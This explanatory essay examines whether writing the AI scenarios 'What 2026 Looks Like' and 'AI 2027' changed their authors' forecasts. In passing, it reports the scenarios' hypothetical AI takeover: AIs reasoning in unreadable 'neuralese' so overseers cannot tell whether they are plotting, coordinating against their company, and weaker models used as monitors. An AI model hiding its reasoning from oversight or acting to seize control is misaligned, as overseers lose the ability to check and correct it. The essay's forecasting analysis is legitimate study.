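# Has writing detailed AI scenarios changed their authors' forecasts? The documented cases

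## How a written scenario could change a forecast, and how one would know

An AI scenario, also called a vignette, is a dated, step-by-step story of how artificial intelligence might develop, which its author offers as a realistic guess. The more usual kind of AI forecast is a probability that a stated event will happen by a stated date. A scenario author has to describe what companies build in one year, how governments react in the next, and what follows from both. Some scenario authors say they learn from this work. If they do, it should somewhat change their expectations about when advanced AI will arrive, how fast it will improve after that, or what else will happen along the way. A few of these authors have also published dated forecasts over several years, so one can check whether their expectations changed.

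Most of the evidence comes from two works with the same lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo. He wrote the first, *What 2026 looks like* (Kokotajlo 2021), while he was a researcher at the Center on Long-Term Risk, an AI safety nonprofit. It describes how AI would develop from 2022 to 2026. OpenAI hired him in 2022. He left in 2024 and founded the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts the future of AI. It published *AI 2027* in April 2025. Kokotajlo wrote that scenario with the forecaster Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and Romeo Dean, and the blogger Scott Alexander rewrote their text to make it more readable. In the scenario, AI systems take over AI research during 2027, and the year ends with superintelligence, meaning AI much better than the best human at every cognitive task.

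### Writing forwards

Kokotajlo wrote *What 2026 looks like* one year at a time. His method was to write a history of 2022, condition on it by assuming that all of it had come true, write what would happen next in 2023, and repeat. He argued that most stories are instead written to reach an ending the author already has in mind, whereas real events unfold from past to future and aren't arranged to make a point.

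The AI 2027 team used the same method with shorter periods and more repetition. They wrote the months up to mid-2025, then the following period, and so on to an ending, without aiming for a particular one. Then they threw the draft away and started again, many times. The exception was a second branch, which they wrote after finishing a first ending in which the race between the United States and China continues and the AIs take control. They wanted this branch to show a more hopeful outcome, so they knew roughly where it had to end. A writer can also learn from failing to find a believable way to reach a chosen ending, but that is a different exercise from asking what happens next.

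A scenario that takes the most likely continuation at every step can end up calmer than the future its author expects. In *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, Lifland told the podcast host Filan (2026) to imagine a 3% chance each month that something extremely strange happens. In any single month it probably won't happen, so an author who always picks the most likely outcome would never include it. Over three years, though, the chance of at least one such event is about two in three. Lifland said the AI 2027 team tried to correct for this and probably didn't go far enough.

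The whole story is also very unlikely to come true. If a scenario had ten steps, and each had an 80% chance given the ones before it (invented numbers, and generous ones), the chance of all ten would be about 11%. Kokotajlo told Collier (2026), in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, that a full story is far less likely to be true than a few targeted claims. So when an author reports that a scenario became "more plausible" in the writing, readers should take this to mean that futures of that general kind now seem more likely to the author, and not as a reason to believe the details.

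Governments and companies often use "scenario" to mean something other than a forecast. *AI Scenarios 2030*, from the British government's science office (GO-Science), describes five contrasting futures built by combining six major uncertainties in different ways. The office doesn't present any of the five as its best guess, so writing them would not tell us much about anyone's forecast. Some of the AI Futures Project's dated stories are not forecasts either. Its *AI 2040: Plan A*, from July 2026, sets out what Kokotajlo's team thinks people should do, and Rodriguez and Cox (2026) present it as a proposal rather than a prediction.

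### What a forecast contains

AI forecasters use "timeline" to mean a forecast of when AI will reach a stated milestone. Takeoff is the period from AI that can automate AI research to AI far more capable than humans, and the main question about it is how long it lasts. Forecasts of the two can change separately. For example, someone might decide that automated research is further off than they had thought, but that takeoff will be faster.

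Forecasters usually spread their belief over many years and then summarise the spread with one date, and there are two common ways to pick the date. The median is the date by which the forecaster gives a 50% chance that the milestone has arrived. The mode is the single most likely year. Take an invented forecaster who spreads belief like this:

| Year of arrival | Probability | Running total |
| --- | --- | --- |
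| 2026 | 10% | 10% |
| 2027 | 20% | 30% |
| 2028 | 18% | 48% |
| 2029 | 12% | 60% |
| Later | 40% | 100% |

The mode is 2027, because no other year gets as much as 20% (the 40% at the bottom is spread thinly over decades). The median is 2029, the year in which the running total passes 50%. If the forecaster moves six points from 2026 and six from 2028 to the years after 2029, the running total at the end of 2029 drops to 48% and the median moves into the 2030s, but the mode is still 2027.

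AI 2027 was in roughly this situation. Alexander explained in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that Kokotajlo's median had moved a year later while the team was working, and that they kept the story's date because 2027 was still his most likely year and changing it would have been annoying. Lifland similarly told Filan that shifting the date, or making the takeoff twice as fast or slow, would have required a lot of rewriting. In November 2025 the AI Futures Project added a note to the scenario saying that 2027 had been the mode and that the medians were somewhat later. An author's forecast can change without the published story changing, so the story's date is a poor guide to whether the author has changed their mind.

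Subtracting a forecaster's median date for automated coding from their median date for AI that beats top experts is not a reliable way to find how long they expect takeoff to last. Lifland warned against it because both distributions have long tails of late dates, and the tails add up. Subtracting his own medians gives three years, but his median for the gap is about one and a quarter years.

### Why writing can change a belief without any new observation

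At first sight, writing a scenario shouldn't change its author's forecast, because the author observes nothing new about AI while writing it. In textbook probability theory, reasoners change a belief only when they learn something new, and an ideal reasoner has already drawn every conclusion that follows from what they know.

People can hold conflicting beliefs without noticing. Someone may believe that a bridge will open in two years, and also that the permit will take nine months, that nobody can order the steel until the permit arrives, that the steel will take eight months, and that assembly will then take ten. Those steps add up to 27 months, but the person may notice the conflict only when writing out the schedule. Revising the two-year estimate is then rational, even though nothing has happened in the world to prompt it.

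The same thing can happen with probabilities. A hypothetical forecaster says there is a 55% chance of some AI milestone by 2030. While writing a story, they reach a point where a war over chip factories might break out, and they put the chance of war at 40%. They think the milestone has a 20% chance of arriving by 2030 if there is a war and a 60% chance if there isn't. Together, these estimates imply an overall chance of 0.4 × 20% + 0.6 × 60% = 44%. That conflicts with the original 55%, so at least one of the numbers must change, but the calculation doesn't show which. The forecaster might lower the 55%, or decide that war is less likely than 40%.

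Lifland and Griffin (2024) built a version of this check into an exercise described in *Scenario forecasting workshop materials and learnings*. Participants wrote a scenario in five stages, ending with superintelligence. They then read each other's drafts and asked what their own median would be if the scenario had come true up to a given stage. If a participant's median would barely move after an astonishing third stage, either the forecast or the scenario is questionable.

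Mostly, though, writing a scenario exposes gaps in a forecast's reasoning rather than errors in its calculations. A phrase like "the two countries agree to pause" is easy to believe without details. To write the scene, an author has to work out who proposes the pause, why the other side trusts it, and what stops either from cheating. Kokotajlo told Collier that a possibility he would have dismissed as crazy sometimes turns out to consist of steps that each make sense, and that an expected one sometimes has plot holes that no amount of effort will fix.

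An author who reasons well can't know beforehand whether writing a scenario will shorten or lengthen their timeline. If they could predict that it would shorten their timeline by two years, they should have shortened it already.

### Four kinds of change

"It changed my mind" can mean several things, and they leave different traces.

- A number moves: the median date for a milestone, the expected length of takeoff, the probability of a catastrophe. This is the easiest change to check and the one people tend to ask about.
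- The author changes their view of how things will happen, while the dates stay where they were. The AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* has an example. While drafting a later story, the team wanted the US and China to agree to a pause, and realised that a robust agreement would be much harder without technology for checking compliance, much of which didn't exist. They went back and put a crash programme to develop it earlier in the story, and they report that this changed their policy priorities in real life.
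- The author meets a question they had never asked. Kokotajlo told Collier that he only thought to ask what chatbots would come to say about their own feelings and place in the world because his 2021 story had reached the point where millions of people were asking them. A new question may have no effect on any forecast for years.
- The author becomes more or less confident. Two forecasters can share a median of 2029 while one gives a 5% chance to dates after 2045 and the other gives 25%. Writing might move a person from one position to the other, in either direction, and a reader who saw only the median would miss it.

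The AI Futures Project warns that an author can become more confident in a view by making it concrete, yet still be confused about the parts of the story they glossed over.

### Other things that could explain a change

A long scenario takes enough time to write that an author's forecast can change for other reasons along the way. Lifland wrote the first draft of what became AI 2027 in early 2024, more than a year before publication. In that time new models came out, and METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, published its trend in the length of tasks that AIs can complete. A forecaster who only read the news would also have changed their mind over that year. Comparing an author's views before and after a project therefore measures the combined effect of the writing and everything else that happened in the meantime.

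Scenario teams often build quantitative models alongside the story, and either can influence the other. In AI 2027, according to Filan's interview, Dean did much of the work on computing power early, and the team carried his results into the story. Lifland's models of timelines and takeoff came later. The takeoff model had some effect on how the team spaced the milestones, but the team mostly used these models to explain reasoning it already had. Kokotajlo later commented under *What 2026 looks like* (2021) that trends and models had been the skeleton of the story and the story was flesh on those bones. If that is right, the broad shape of what he expected came before the prose, and any effect of writing should appear mainly in the details.

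The influence of colleagues is harder to separate from the effect of writing. The AI 2027 team ran about 25 tabletop exercises, games in which people play companies, governments and AIs through an imagined sequence of events, and took comments from more than 100 people. After publication, the AI Futures Project's *About Us* page listed a reward of at least $250 for anyone who changed the team's mind on an important forecast enough that the scenario would have been substantially different. Discussion doesn't always change people's forecasts, however. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, 22 forecasters and experts who disagreed about whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe this century worked together to find the questions that divided them. One group put the chance at 20% and the other at 0.12%, and neither moved substantially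 towards the other. Those people were chosen because they disagreed, though, and a small team that shares an office and an outlook may well be easier to sway.

The last rival explanation is that people tend to rate an event as more likely after imagining it in detail. It is the most awkward one because writing a scenario involves exactly that kind of imagining. Psychologists have found the effect in experiments on much simpler events, and the AI Futures Project concedes the point in a footnote to its essay on scenario scrutiny. An author influenced this way would find the future they wrote about more plausible, just as they would after a real discovery.

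Still, bias and learning should differ in a few ways that an outsider could check. The bias makes whatever the author described seem more probable, so it can't easily explain why an author would find a story less likely after writing it. It would also work on incompatible stories, so an author who finds each of five contradictory futures likelier after writing it has not discovered anything about the future. And someone who has learned something can usually point to where in the story they learned it, such as a treaty that wouldn't hold.

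### What would count as good evidence

A convincing case needs dated statements of what the author believed before and after writing the scenario, and an explanation that attributes the change to the writing.

The earlier statement matters because people who have changed their minds often recall their old view as closer to the new one than it was. It also has to concern the same milestone as the later statement. One person's forecasts for "AGI", "superhuman coder" and "superintelligence" can be years apart, so a shift from one term to another can look like a change of mind. The later statement should come soon after the writing, since each extra month brings more news that could also change the forecast. The stated cause should be specific. "I could not make the pause work without a means of inspection, so I now think inspection comes first" is much better evidence than "Writing this taught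 me a lot", because a reader can check whether the scenario has that problem.

Even all three together fall short of proof. Authors can be wrong about why they changed their minds, particularly when they spent the same months reading papers, fitting curves and arguing with colleagues. A team that writes one scenario has no comparison team that did the same research without writing one. Selection is also a problem, because people whose forecasts didn't change during the writing have little reason to publish that fact, and most people who recommend scenario writing enjoy doing it.

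## Notes made at the time: "What 2026 Looks Like" and its comment thread

Kokotajlo posted *What 2026 looks like* on 6 August 2021, more than a year before OpenAI released ChatGPT. It appeared on LessWrong, a discussion forum where many AI safety researchers write. In the introduction and in some of his replies to comments, he described what he had learned from writing it. The work was still fresh and nobody yet knew how the predictions would turn out, so hindsight can't have influenced these remarks, as it could have influenced what he said later.

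### The workshop

The story began as an exercise at an online event. Kokotajlo (2021), in *Vignettes workshop*, invited people to write plausible histories of the future on 25 and 26 June. AI Impacts, a research group that studies how AI may develop, hosted the event, and Katja Grace organised it with Kokotajlo. Participants would write a history, read each other's, criticise the implausible parts, amend their own and repeat. They didn't need literary talent or even realistic views, because they could start with whatever they had and improve it. The plan's fourth step was to "better understand your own views" about how advanced AI may arrive, so the organisers hoped from the start that the exercise would change the writers.

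AI Impacts' *AI Vignettes Project* (2021), an October post describing the wider effort, gives more specific aims. The first was to check that abstract views about AI, including both extinction scenarios and proposed safe ones, had at least one plausible concrete version. The other aims, which don't test particular views, were to build better intuitions, notice recurring themes, and illustrate a wide enough range of futures to reduce bias.

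Kokotajlo wrote the first half of his story at the workshop and the second half, which he found harder, over the following weeks. He thanked a long list of people who had read drafts and apologised to those he had forgotten, some of whom he thought had probably influenced him more than the people he named. There is no public record of what, if anything, these early readers changed in his thinking.

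The introduction to "What 2026 Looks Like" gives several reasons for the exercise. Working out a concrete example can make an outcome look likelier, or less likely, than it did before. People who discuss the future seriously also tend to stay general, asking for instance whether one power or several will control advanced AI. Readers had also found the "tales of doom" by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano helpful, although those stories had no dates or numbers. The introduction also quotes Buck Shlegeris, another AI safety researcher, who wanted someone to write down world GDP for every year up to an explosion in AI capability. Shlegeris said he couldn't write a single consistent version of that story unless takeoff was ridiculously fast. If many people tried to write a consistent slow-takeoff story and all of them failed, that would be some evidence against a slow takeoff, although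 it might only show that the task is hard.

Kokotajlo had to invent things to reach the level of detail he wanted, and he had to keep asking what would really happen to stay realistic. In the introduction to *What 2026 looks like*, he wrote that this made it "painfully obvious how little I know about the future". At numerous points he decided that what he had written seemed implausible, couldn't think of anything better, and moved on. He expected reality to diverge from the story quickly.

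That remark is the first dated sign that the writing affected him, and it concerns his confidence. He gave no number, and the post doesn't show whether he spread his probabilities over more years afterwards or only felt humbler.

Some of the story's content plainly came from views he could have held without writing it. For the falling cost of training AI models, he started from forecasts by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, but assumed that hardware and algorithms would improve about 50% faster than she expected in the near term and that companies would be willing to spend somewhat less. He told Collier that he got the story's models with trillions of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a neural network) by extending the recent growth in model size.

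### Chatbot class consciousness

The clearest thing Kokotajlo got from the writing was a question about what he calls chatbot class consciousness, which he describes in the last part of the story. He meant chatbots settling on a shared account of what they are and what they want. The name comes from Karl Marx's term for workers coming to see themselves as a group with common interests.

In the story this happens through ordinary commercial steps. By 2026 hundreds of millions of people talk regularly to chatbots, and they ask about the chatbots' feelings or desires millions of times a day. A chatbot that doesn't know it is a neural network gives disappointing answers, so training pushes chatbots to learn about themselves. At first they contradict themselves between conversations, which embarrasses the companies, so the companies train them to give a consistent account. Denials of feelings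 bore users, and many people don't believe them. So the chatbots end up describing some things as painful and others as pleasant, complaining that the system is unjust, and hoping for a world in which humans and AIs live in harmony, though nobody in the story can show whether they mean it. Users share the best excerpts, and millions more ask the same questions hoping for the same answers.

On 8 August 2021, two days after publishing, Kokotajlo wrote in the comments that he had never considered this idea before writing the story. In 2026 he similarly told Collier that he thought to ask the question only when he got to that part of the scenario. He wrote the 2021 comment before events had given him any credit to claim, so the later account is unlikely to be a flattering reconstruction.

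None of the steps required new information about AI. In 2021 anyone could have guessed that people would ask chatbots personal questions and that companies would train chatbots to please them. One reader commented that the idea seemed so obvious afterwards that they couldn't believe they hadn't thought of it. Kokotajlo seems to have held these beliefs already, and writing the story made him put them in order and ask what came next.

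His answer to the question held up less well. In October 2023 he wrote in the same thread that he was basically reversing the prediction. Users did dislike the sanitised chatbots, as he had expected, but he had missed that the best models would be the biggest ones and that only a handful of large companies would control them. With so little competition, the companies could agree to train their AIs not to discuss sentience or AI rights, and most people would use those AIs anyway because they worked best. He added that he could probably have foreseen this in 2021 if he had thought longer and more carefully.

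By 2026 he had moved part of the way back. He told Collier that he had been partly right and partly wrong. Companies had started with canned denials, as in the story, but had not kept to them. Anthropic was putting a lot of effort into shaping its AI's character, while OpenAI was treating its own more as a tool. He thought he had probably put too much weight on market forces. He had also not predicted that users would post chatbots' strange statements about themselves online, where they would enter later models' training data and reinforce the behavior. Writing the story led him to a question he worked on for five years, but not to a stable forecast.

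### What the replies changed

A story with dates and details is easier to argue with than an abstract view, and readers did argue with "What 2026 Looks Like". Their replies had quite different effects.

The commenter orthonormal predicted that AI would end pseudonymity on the internet, because software could easily match a person's writing style and posting habits across accounts, which took detective work in 2021. It could also expose people through things they had posted years earlier. Kokotajlo accepted this as a new consideration. It would change daily life in the story, but none of the story's dates depend on it.

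Zach Stein-Perlman objected that governments did too little in the story, where political polarisation paralyses Western governments and the rules that exist are patchy and poorly enforced. He argued that once AI had become so important and visible, any functional government would be regulating it, or at least influencing companies through the threat of regulation. Kokotajlo conceded part of this. He had raised the question himself in June, when his invitation to the workshop gave two examples of criticisms participants might make. The first was "Wouldn't the US government do something at that point?" The gap still got through drafting and early readers, which suggests that an author can know the right question to ask about a scenario and still fail to apply it to his own.

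In another exchange, steven0461 thought the story had culture changing too fast, and found it easier to imagine such effects over ten years than over one. One of his examples was the internet splitting into separate ideological territories, each with its own apps and censorship. Kokotajlo defended the general direction, since a separate world of right-wing media already existed, but agreed that it was probably too bold to expect a complete right-wing set of services by about 2024, and said he should think more about it. The story still has the internet divided into territories in 2026, so his concession appears only in the comments.

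steven0461 had also asked whether AI could be used against propaganda, for example by training it on true and false claims until it could tell the two apart. Here Kokotajlo didn't move. Propaganda, he replied, usually works through what it emphasises and how it presents the facts, and is seldom false in a way that both sides would accept. He expected each faction to build AIs that filtered out the other factions' propaganda.

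A few replies led Kokotajlo to edit or annotate the text. Rohin Shah, who wrote a newsletter summarising AI safety research, posted a draft summary that described the story as qualitative, without forecasts of quantities such as the computing power of the largest training run or world GDP. Kokotajlo edited the story in response. The current text states that in 2024 the largest run uses about 5×10^25 arithmetic operations and any effect of AI on GDP is too small to detect. In June 2024 a reader pointed out that the figure for the largest run was exactly the central estimate of Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends, for the largest run so far.

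Katja Grace told Kokotajlo he had probably exaggerated when he wrote that most Americans get their news from Twitter, Reddit and similar sites, since many people over forty use television, radio and print. He kept the sentence and added her correction beside it. The day after posting, he added another note because he had learned that China's chatbot market was already worth $420 million a year and had ten million active users. His story had described people paying for chatbots in 2022 as something new.

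In one exchange, Kokotajlo described evidence that would shorten his timeline. The commenter avturchin noticed that the story's largest models of 2023 had about half a trillion parameters, only a few times more than OpenAI's GPT-3 in 2020. He had heard a rumour that GPT-4 might have 32 trillion. Kokotajlo confirmed that he expected growth to slow a lot, at least for "dense" models, in which every parameter takes part in every calculation. He said that if a dense model of 32 trillion parameters appeared by 2023, he would be surprised and would shorten his timeline, unless the model performed worse than its size suggested. The exchange didn't change his dates, and no company announced such a model in 2023.

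There is no record of any reply changing Kokotajlo's overall median. One possible reason is that well-informed readers mostly agreed with him. He later recalled that people he knew at Anthropic and OpenAI had found the post about right. Even people who posted competing predictions were friendly. One wrote a year-by-year list, and Kokotajlo thanked them for the ideas while disagreeing on several points. He expected models to grow more slowly than the commenter did, thought video would be easier for AI to understand than the commenter did, and guessed that AI would at first create more programming jobs than it destroyed.

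One reader suggested that the length of a scenario's time steps could affect its pace. If two copies of the same person wrote about the future, one in one-year steps and the other in two-year steps, the second might tell much the same story but have it take twice as long. The reader thought the real effect was probably smaller than that, but would have been surprised if it were zero. If the reader was right, some of the pace of *What 2026 looks like* comes from its year-by-year format, and an author who took that pace as a discovery about AI would be misled. A scenario writer could check for this by drafting the same period twice with different steps.

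### Errors that nobody caught

When Collier went through the story with Kokotajlo in 2026, much of it had proved accurate. His "bureaucracies", in which several AI calls work together on a task, closely resembled the agent systems companies later built, and his account of AIs writing "notes to self" was an early description of what people now call chain of thought. Three of the mistakes they discussed are useful here because neither writing the story nor the comment thread had exposed them.

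The largest miss was propaganda, which gets more space than almost any other subject. In the story, political campaigns train models on whether a message shifts opinion, recommendation systems nudge users away from forbidden views, and by 2026 people live inside a few large ideological blocs. "I think I basically missed this," he told Collier. He thought the cause was political. In 2021 many technology companies seemed to be openly on the left and to be steering debate through moderation, and he had assumed they would keep doing this with better tools until conservatives built their own internet. Instead the practice fell out of favour, some companies changed sides, and Elon Musk bought Twitter.

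Kokotajlo remained very unsure how large the effect was. He thought it might be as large as he had predicted without anyone having noticed, or close to nothing. But the forecast failed as an account of visible events, and the way he wrote the story probably contributed. An author who asks each year what would most naturally happen next will tend to extend the current trend, and this method gives no warning that a trend is about to reverse. steven0461 came closest to raising this problem, but he questioned how fast the internet would split, and Kokotajlo answered only that point.

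The second error concerned chip factories. In the story, the shortage of AI chips eases in 2024 because the industry has built many new factories and AI has begun to help design chips. The shortage actually continued, and Collier noted that nearly all the new factories had run late. Kokotajlo agreed that he had probably overestimated how quickly they would come, though his predictions included too few numbers to judge by how much. Collier suggested that people who expect rapid AI progress tend to underestimate how slowly physical things get done. Kokotajlo said he used to believe this but now thought it was a myth. He took the error as a lesson about factories rather than about his wider view, pointing out that the story also had no self-driving cars and no boost to GDP, and that its hundreds of millions of chatbot users had turned out to be too few.

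The third mistake concerned video games, which Kokotajlo's AI assistants of 2026 play with their owners while chatting. He had assumed this would be easy because researchers already knew how to train AIs to play games, but he hadn't thought about the cost. Most games are visual and many run in real time, so a model would have to process a huge number of images, and a company offering the feature would earn little extra from it. He told Collier he "should have done more napkin math" about the business side. He had made the same error about chatbot class consciousness, which he corrected in 2023. Both times he had worked out what the technology could do and what users would enjoy, but hadn't asked in enough detail what companies would gain by providing it.

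Kokotajlo also got the route to AI agents wrong. In the story, researchers get there by training language models on games, beginning with the board game Diplomacy, in which players negotiate and betray each other. He said companies instead trained their models on tasks in mathematics, coding and web research. Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten, listed Diplomacy among the story's few errors because the story had an AI first beating humans at the game in 2025, when it actually happened in late 2022. But Kokotajlo recalled that the AI matched good human players only because its opponents didn't know they were playing a machine.

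### The year he did not publish

Kokotajlo planned to continue the scenario past 2026 but never published the rest. In the introduction to *What 2026 looks like*, he wrote that he was posting 2022 to 2026 first so that readers' comments would help him write the later years. He meant to continue until the story reached extinction, utopia or the singularity, the point at which technology starts advancing faster than people can follow.

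He explained why in a review he added beneath the post soon after ChatGPT's launch. In his unfinished draft of 2027, the AIs take over. He wrote that a takeover seemed imminent given how the story had developed. He found it "difficult and confusing" to write about and wanted to publish the earlier years first, and he never got around to finishing.

It's hard to say how the missing chapter affected his views. His explanation could mean that following the story forward led him to a takeover in 2027, but the trends he based the story on already implied one that year. He reported no change in his dates as a result of the draft. He did learn that he couldn't yet describe a takeover to his own satisfaction, and that was the part of the story that mattered most for his concerns about AI.

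The omission also limited the feedback he got from the thread. He believed that many readers who expected advanced AI to be more than twenty years away had found the story about right without noticing that its 2026 AIs were close to being able to speed up AI research. Those readers would surely have objected to the 2027 chapter, and their objections might have been more useful to him than their agreement with the earlier chapters.

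Kokotajlo received some of these objections after the review, when he mentioned that the full story might have reached Dyson swarms, vast fleets of solar collectors around the Sun, by 2028 or 2029. One commenter thought this was physically close to impossible. Another, weverka, attacked a paper Kokotajlo had cited, in which machines take Mercury apart to supply the material. Kokotajlo rejected weverka's first argument, that nobody could concentrate sunlight that strongly. He accepted the second, that the equipment on Mercury would melt unless it could shed an enormous amount of heat, and said he would write to the paper's authors about it. He called the problem "tricky though perhaps not insoluble". It affected his view of what might happen after takeoff, but not of when takeoff would begin.

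In the same review, Kokotajlo wrote that his timelines had shortened somewhat since August 2021. He had since joined OpenAI, but he said most of the change came from public information, not from things he had seen inside the company. He didn't mention writing the story as a cause. A reader replied that his timelines should be getting longer, because the story had GPT-3 becoming obsolete in 2022, which had not quite happened. Kokotajlo admitted he had expected the models of December 2022 to be somewhat better than the ones the public could use.

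## What the authors of AI 2027 say the work changed in their views

In 2021 Kokotajlo stopped his story just as its AIs were about to speed up AI research. *AI 2027* continues past that point to superintelligence and beyond. Several of its authors have described what they learned from making it, mostly in blog posts and interviews after publication. Scott Alexander published a list of ten things he learned, and Lifland described an ending the team tried and failed to write.

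### How the team made the scenario

Lifland told Filan that he had only a little help from Kokotajlo on the first draft, in early 2024. Thomas Larsen, who had founded the advocacy group Center for AI Policy, joined around the middle of that year. The three then worked on nearly every part of the story for nine months. Romeo Dean, a Harvard student who specialises in AI hardware, worked part-time and did the forecasts on security and computing power. Alexander joined as a volunteer in October. Many features of the first draft lasted to the end, though Lifland says a lot changed too.

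Kokotajlo gives a later starting date. In *forecasts vs. fiction (ft. daniel kokotajlo)*, an interview with the journalist Jasmine Sun on jasmi.news, he said the team first wrote the draft that became AI 2027 in December 2024. The two men are probably describing different drafts, because the team repeatedly scrapped its text and started over. The biggest round of outside comments came on the December version, and the authors spent the next couple of months working through them while Alexander rewrote the prose. Kokotajlo said the project took five people working full-time for more than half a year. He had spent about two months at half-time on his 2021 post.

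When the story reached the strangest parts of 2027, the authors would stop writing and run tabletop exercises, or war games. According to the AI Futures Project's *About Us* page, 8 to 14 people play for four hours, starting in April 2027 of the scenario, when an American company has just built an AI that codes better than any human and China has stolen a copy. The team starts there because it considers April 2027 the last point in the story that comes anywhere close to a robust prediction. Most games end with superintelligence. Every game has cyberattacks, some have an invasion of Taiwan, and a few have ended in a world war. The team considered turning one of the games into the scenario, but decided to write its own story and borrow ideas from the games.

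Some changes to the story came from the news. In an early draft, SB 1047, a Californian bill to regulate the most powerful AI models, became law. The bill failed, and the published scenario has almost no meaningful regulation. The authors also thought they would have to predict the winner of the 2024 presidential election, until they realised they would publish after it.

The scenario has a single leading American company, called OpenBrain, because OpenAI seemed to be ahead of its rivals in early 2024. As publication approached, the authors began to think that several companies might be close together, but they kept the single leader, as they had kept the story's date, to avoid the rewriting. Lifland told Filan that he now thinks a close race is more likely, and that the team could perhaps have anticipated this from how widely computing power was spread among the companies.

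Nearly all of this comes from the authors' memories, which aren't perfect. Kokotajlo first told jasmi.news that he had taken part in the vignettes workshop in 2019, and then corrected himself. On the day AI 2027 came out, he said in the Dwarkesh Podcast's *2027 Intelligence Explosion* (2025) that he had "chickened out" of the last chapter of his 2021 post and deleted it, but in 2022 he had written that he had a draft he never got around to finishing. These slips are minor, but the authors could also misremember where an idea came from.

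### What Scott Alexander changed his mind about

Soon after publication, Alexander wrote *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, an Astral Codex Ten post listing ten things he had "updated on after working on the scenario". He explained his reasoning on each and said the rest of the team might not share his opinions. He didn't give probabilities from before and after, so we can't tell from the list whether a view moved from, say, 5% to 15% or from 40% to 80%.

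Alexander's role also makes the list hard to interpret, because he didn't work out the plot. He said on the Dwarkesh Podcast that the scenario was a giant spreadsheet when he first read it, and that having a specific story made AI much more concrete for him after ten or fifteen years of thinking about it. But he also said he had learned a huge amount from talking to Kokotajlo. In his launch post for Astral Codex Ten, he wrote that he had been trying to absorb his colleagues' worldview well enough to do it justice. So their influence is especially hard to rule out in his case.

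The first item on Alexander's list is that AI will frighten people with hacking before it frightens them with biological weapons. AIs are improving especially quickly at coding, hackers don't need laboratory supplies, and there are more hackers than would-be terrorists. He expects that once AIs are good at cyberwarfare, governments will feel they have to step in. That would be bad for open models, whose developers would have to guarantee that nobody could train them to hack, and for people who want to pause AI, since no government wants to fall behind an enemy with automated hackers. But it would help protect against biological weapons, because governments might already have some rules in place when AIs learned to make them. The prediction seems to rest on general knowledge, and the scenario seems to have been more useful for working out its consequences.

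The second item concerns the period just before superintelligence. If both governments know the United States will reach it three months before China, China has a reason to do something drastic, such as bombing American data centres, and the United States has a reason to use its advantage as soon as it can. Alexander compares this to the late 1940s, when America had nuclear weapons and the Soviet Union was about to get them. He thinks the danger might also create an opening for a deal. On the Dwarkesh Podcast he said that reading the specific story had made him see why people worried so much about an arms race with China. This is the closest he comes to crediting the story itself. But he had presumably met the idea of an arms race before, so his view could have changed because the story was vivid rather than because he learned something new from it.

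#### The software-only singularity

The third item matters most for how fast AI improves. Sceptics say progress should be slowed by the time it takes to build more computing power for better AI, and by the factories and permits needed to automate the economy. If both limits hold, AIs get a little smarter, automate a little more of the economy, including chip factories, and use the new chips to get a little smarter again. That could take decades. In AI 2027, the limit on computing power is much weaker because AIs find better algorithms for the chips that already exist. The result is a data centre full of superintelligences in a world that otherwise looks the same. Alexander calls this a software-only singularity.

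He gives a calculation in Astral Codex Ten. About half of AI progress since 2020 has come from better algorithms, and the rest from more computing power. Suppose AIs make algorithms improve ten times faster while computing power stays fixed. Progress from computing power stops and progress from algorithms runs at ten times its old speed, so overall progress is 0.5 × 10 = 5 times as fast as before.

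Sceptics reply that researchers need computing power to test new algorithms, so a fixed supply of chips limits algorithmic progress too. Alexander partly agrees, but thinks smarter or faster researchers could find many small ways to get more out of the same chips. The team also asked AI researchers how much faster their work would go with many AI helpers but no extra computing power, and most said somewhat faster. Alexander argues that these gains would compound, because each improvement helps to produce the next, and that the takeoff would last about a year.

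Lifland described to Filan how the team calculated the estimate of a year. They guessed how long human researchers would need to get from one milestone to the next without AI, then divided by how much AI would speed up the work. His example, from memory, was a step that would take humans three years, done at five times the usual speed, which comes to about seven months. The team based the speed-ups partly on surveys. The human-only times were rougher, and Lifland thought the method's biggest weakness was that it is hard to know how to ask anyone about those times. He later replaced the model with a more complicated one.

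Alexander changed his mind about takeoff mainly because of his colleagues' research, so his new view is only as reliable as their estimates. He couldn't find out whether research would run ten times faster by rewriting a scene in which it does.

#### Open models and unreadable thoughts

The fourth item is that open models, which anyone can download and run, won't do much to keep the leading companies' AIs in check. Open models are a year or two behind the leaders, and in the scenario the intelligence explosion takes only a year or two. So when the leaders' AIs pass human level, the best open models are only somewhat better than the best AIs of 2025. Alexander adds that governments worried about hacking might also press companies such as Meta and DeepSeek to stop releasing open models.

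Putting a plot in order helps a writer notice that two such beliefs are connected. But the conclusion depends heavily on the length of the takeoff, so Alexander's fourth update is mostly a consequence of his third. Lifland told Filan that his median time from automated coding to superintelligence was two years, with about a one-in-five chance of its taking ten years or more. If it took ten, an open model two years behind the leaders could be past human level long before anyone had superintelligence.

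The fifth item concerns how AIs think and communicate. Many current AIs write out their reasoning in English before they answer, and researchers can read it. In the ending where AIs take over, the company has let them think in "neuralese", streams of numbers from inside the neural network that they can also send directly to each other. This makes them more capable, but nobody can check whether they are plotting. In the other ending, the company accepts weaker performance and has the AIs reason in English again. It monitors them, perhaps with older models that aren't clever enough to plot, and the AIs never manage to coordinate against it.

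This looks more like something Alexander got from the story than anything else on the list does. Both endings start from the same situation, which makes it easy to see the decisions that separate them. But the authors chose how each branch would turn out, so comparing them doesn't test whether readable reasoning would save anyone. The hopeful branch also includes a several-month delay, so a reader can't tell how much the delay contributed to the good outcome.

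#### A few people inside the company

Alexander took the title of his sixth item, "Ten people on the inside", from a LessWrong post, and says he got the same impression from AI 2027. If things go as fast as they do in the scenario, nobody has time to build a popular campaign or pass a safety law. In that case, whether the AI is safe depends on the company's leaders, the skill of its alignment team (the researchers who try to make AIs pursue the goals people intend), and how much the other employees complain.

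This made him doubt the campaigns that urge safety-conscious people to quit AI companies. He was tempted to tell such people to join instead, unless they were talented enough to greatly speed up the research, but he admitted he hadn't checked the idea with experts. He also argued that requiring companies to publish their safety cases would raise the number of people looking at their plans from tens to hundreds.

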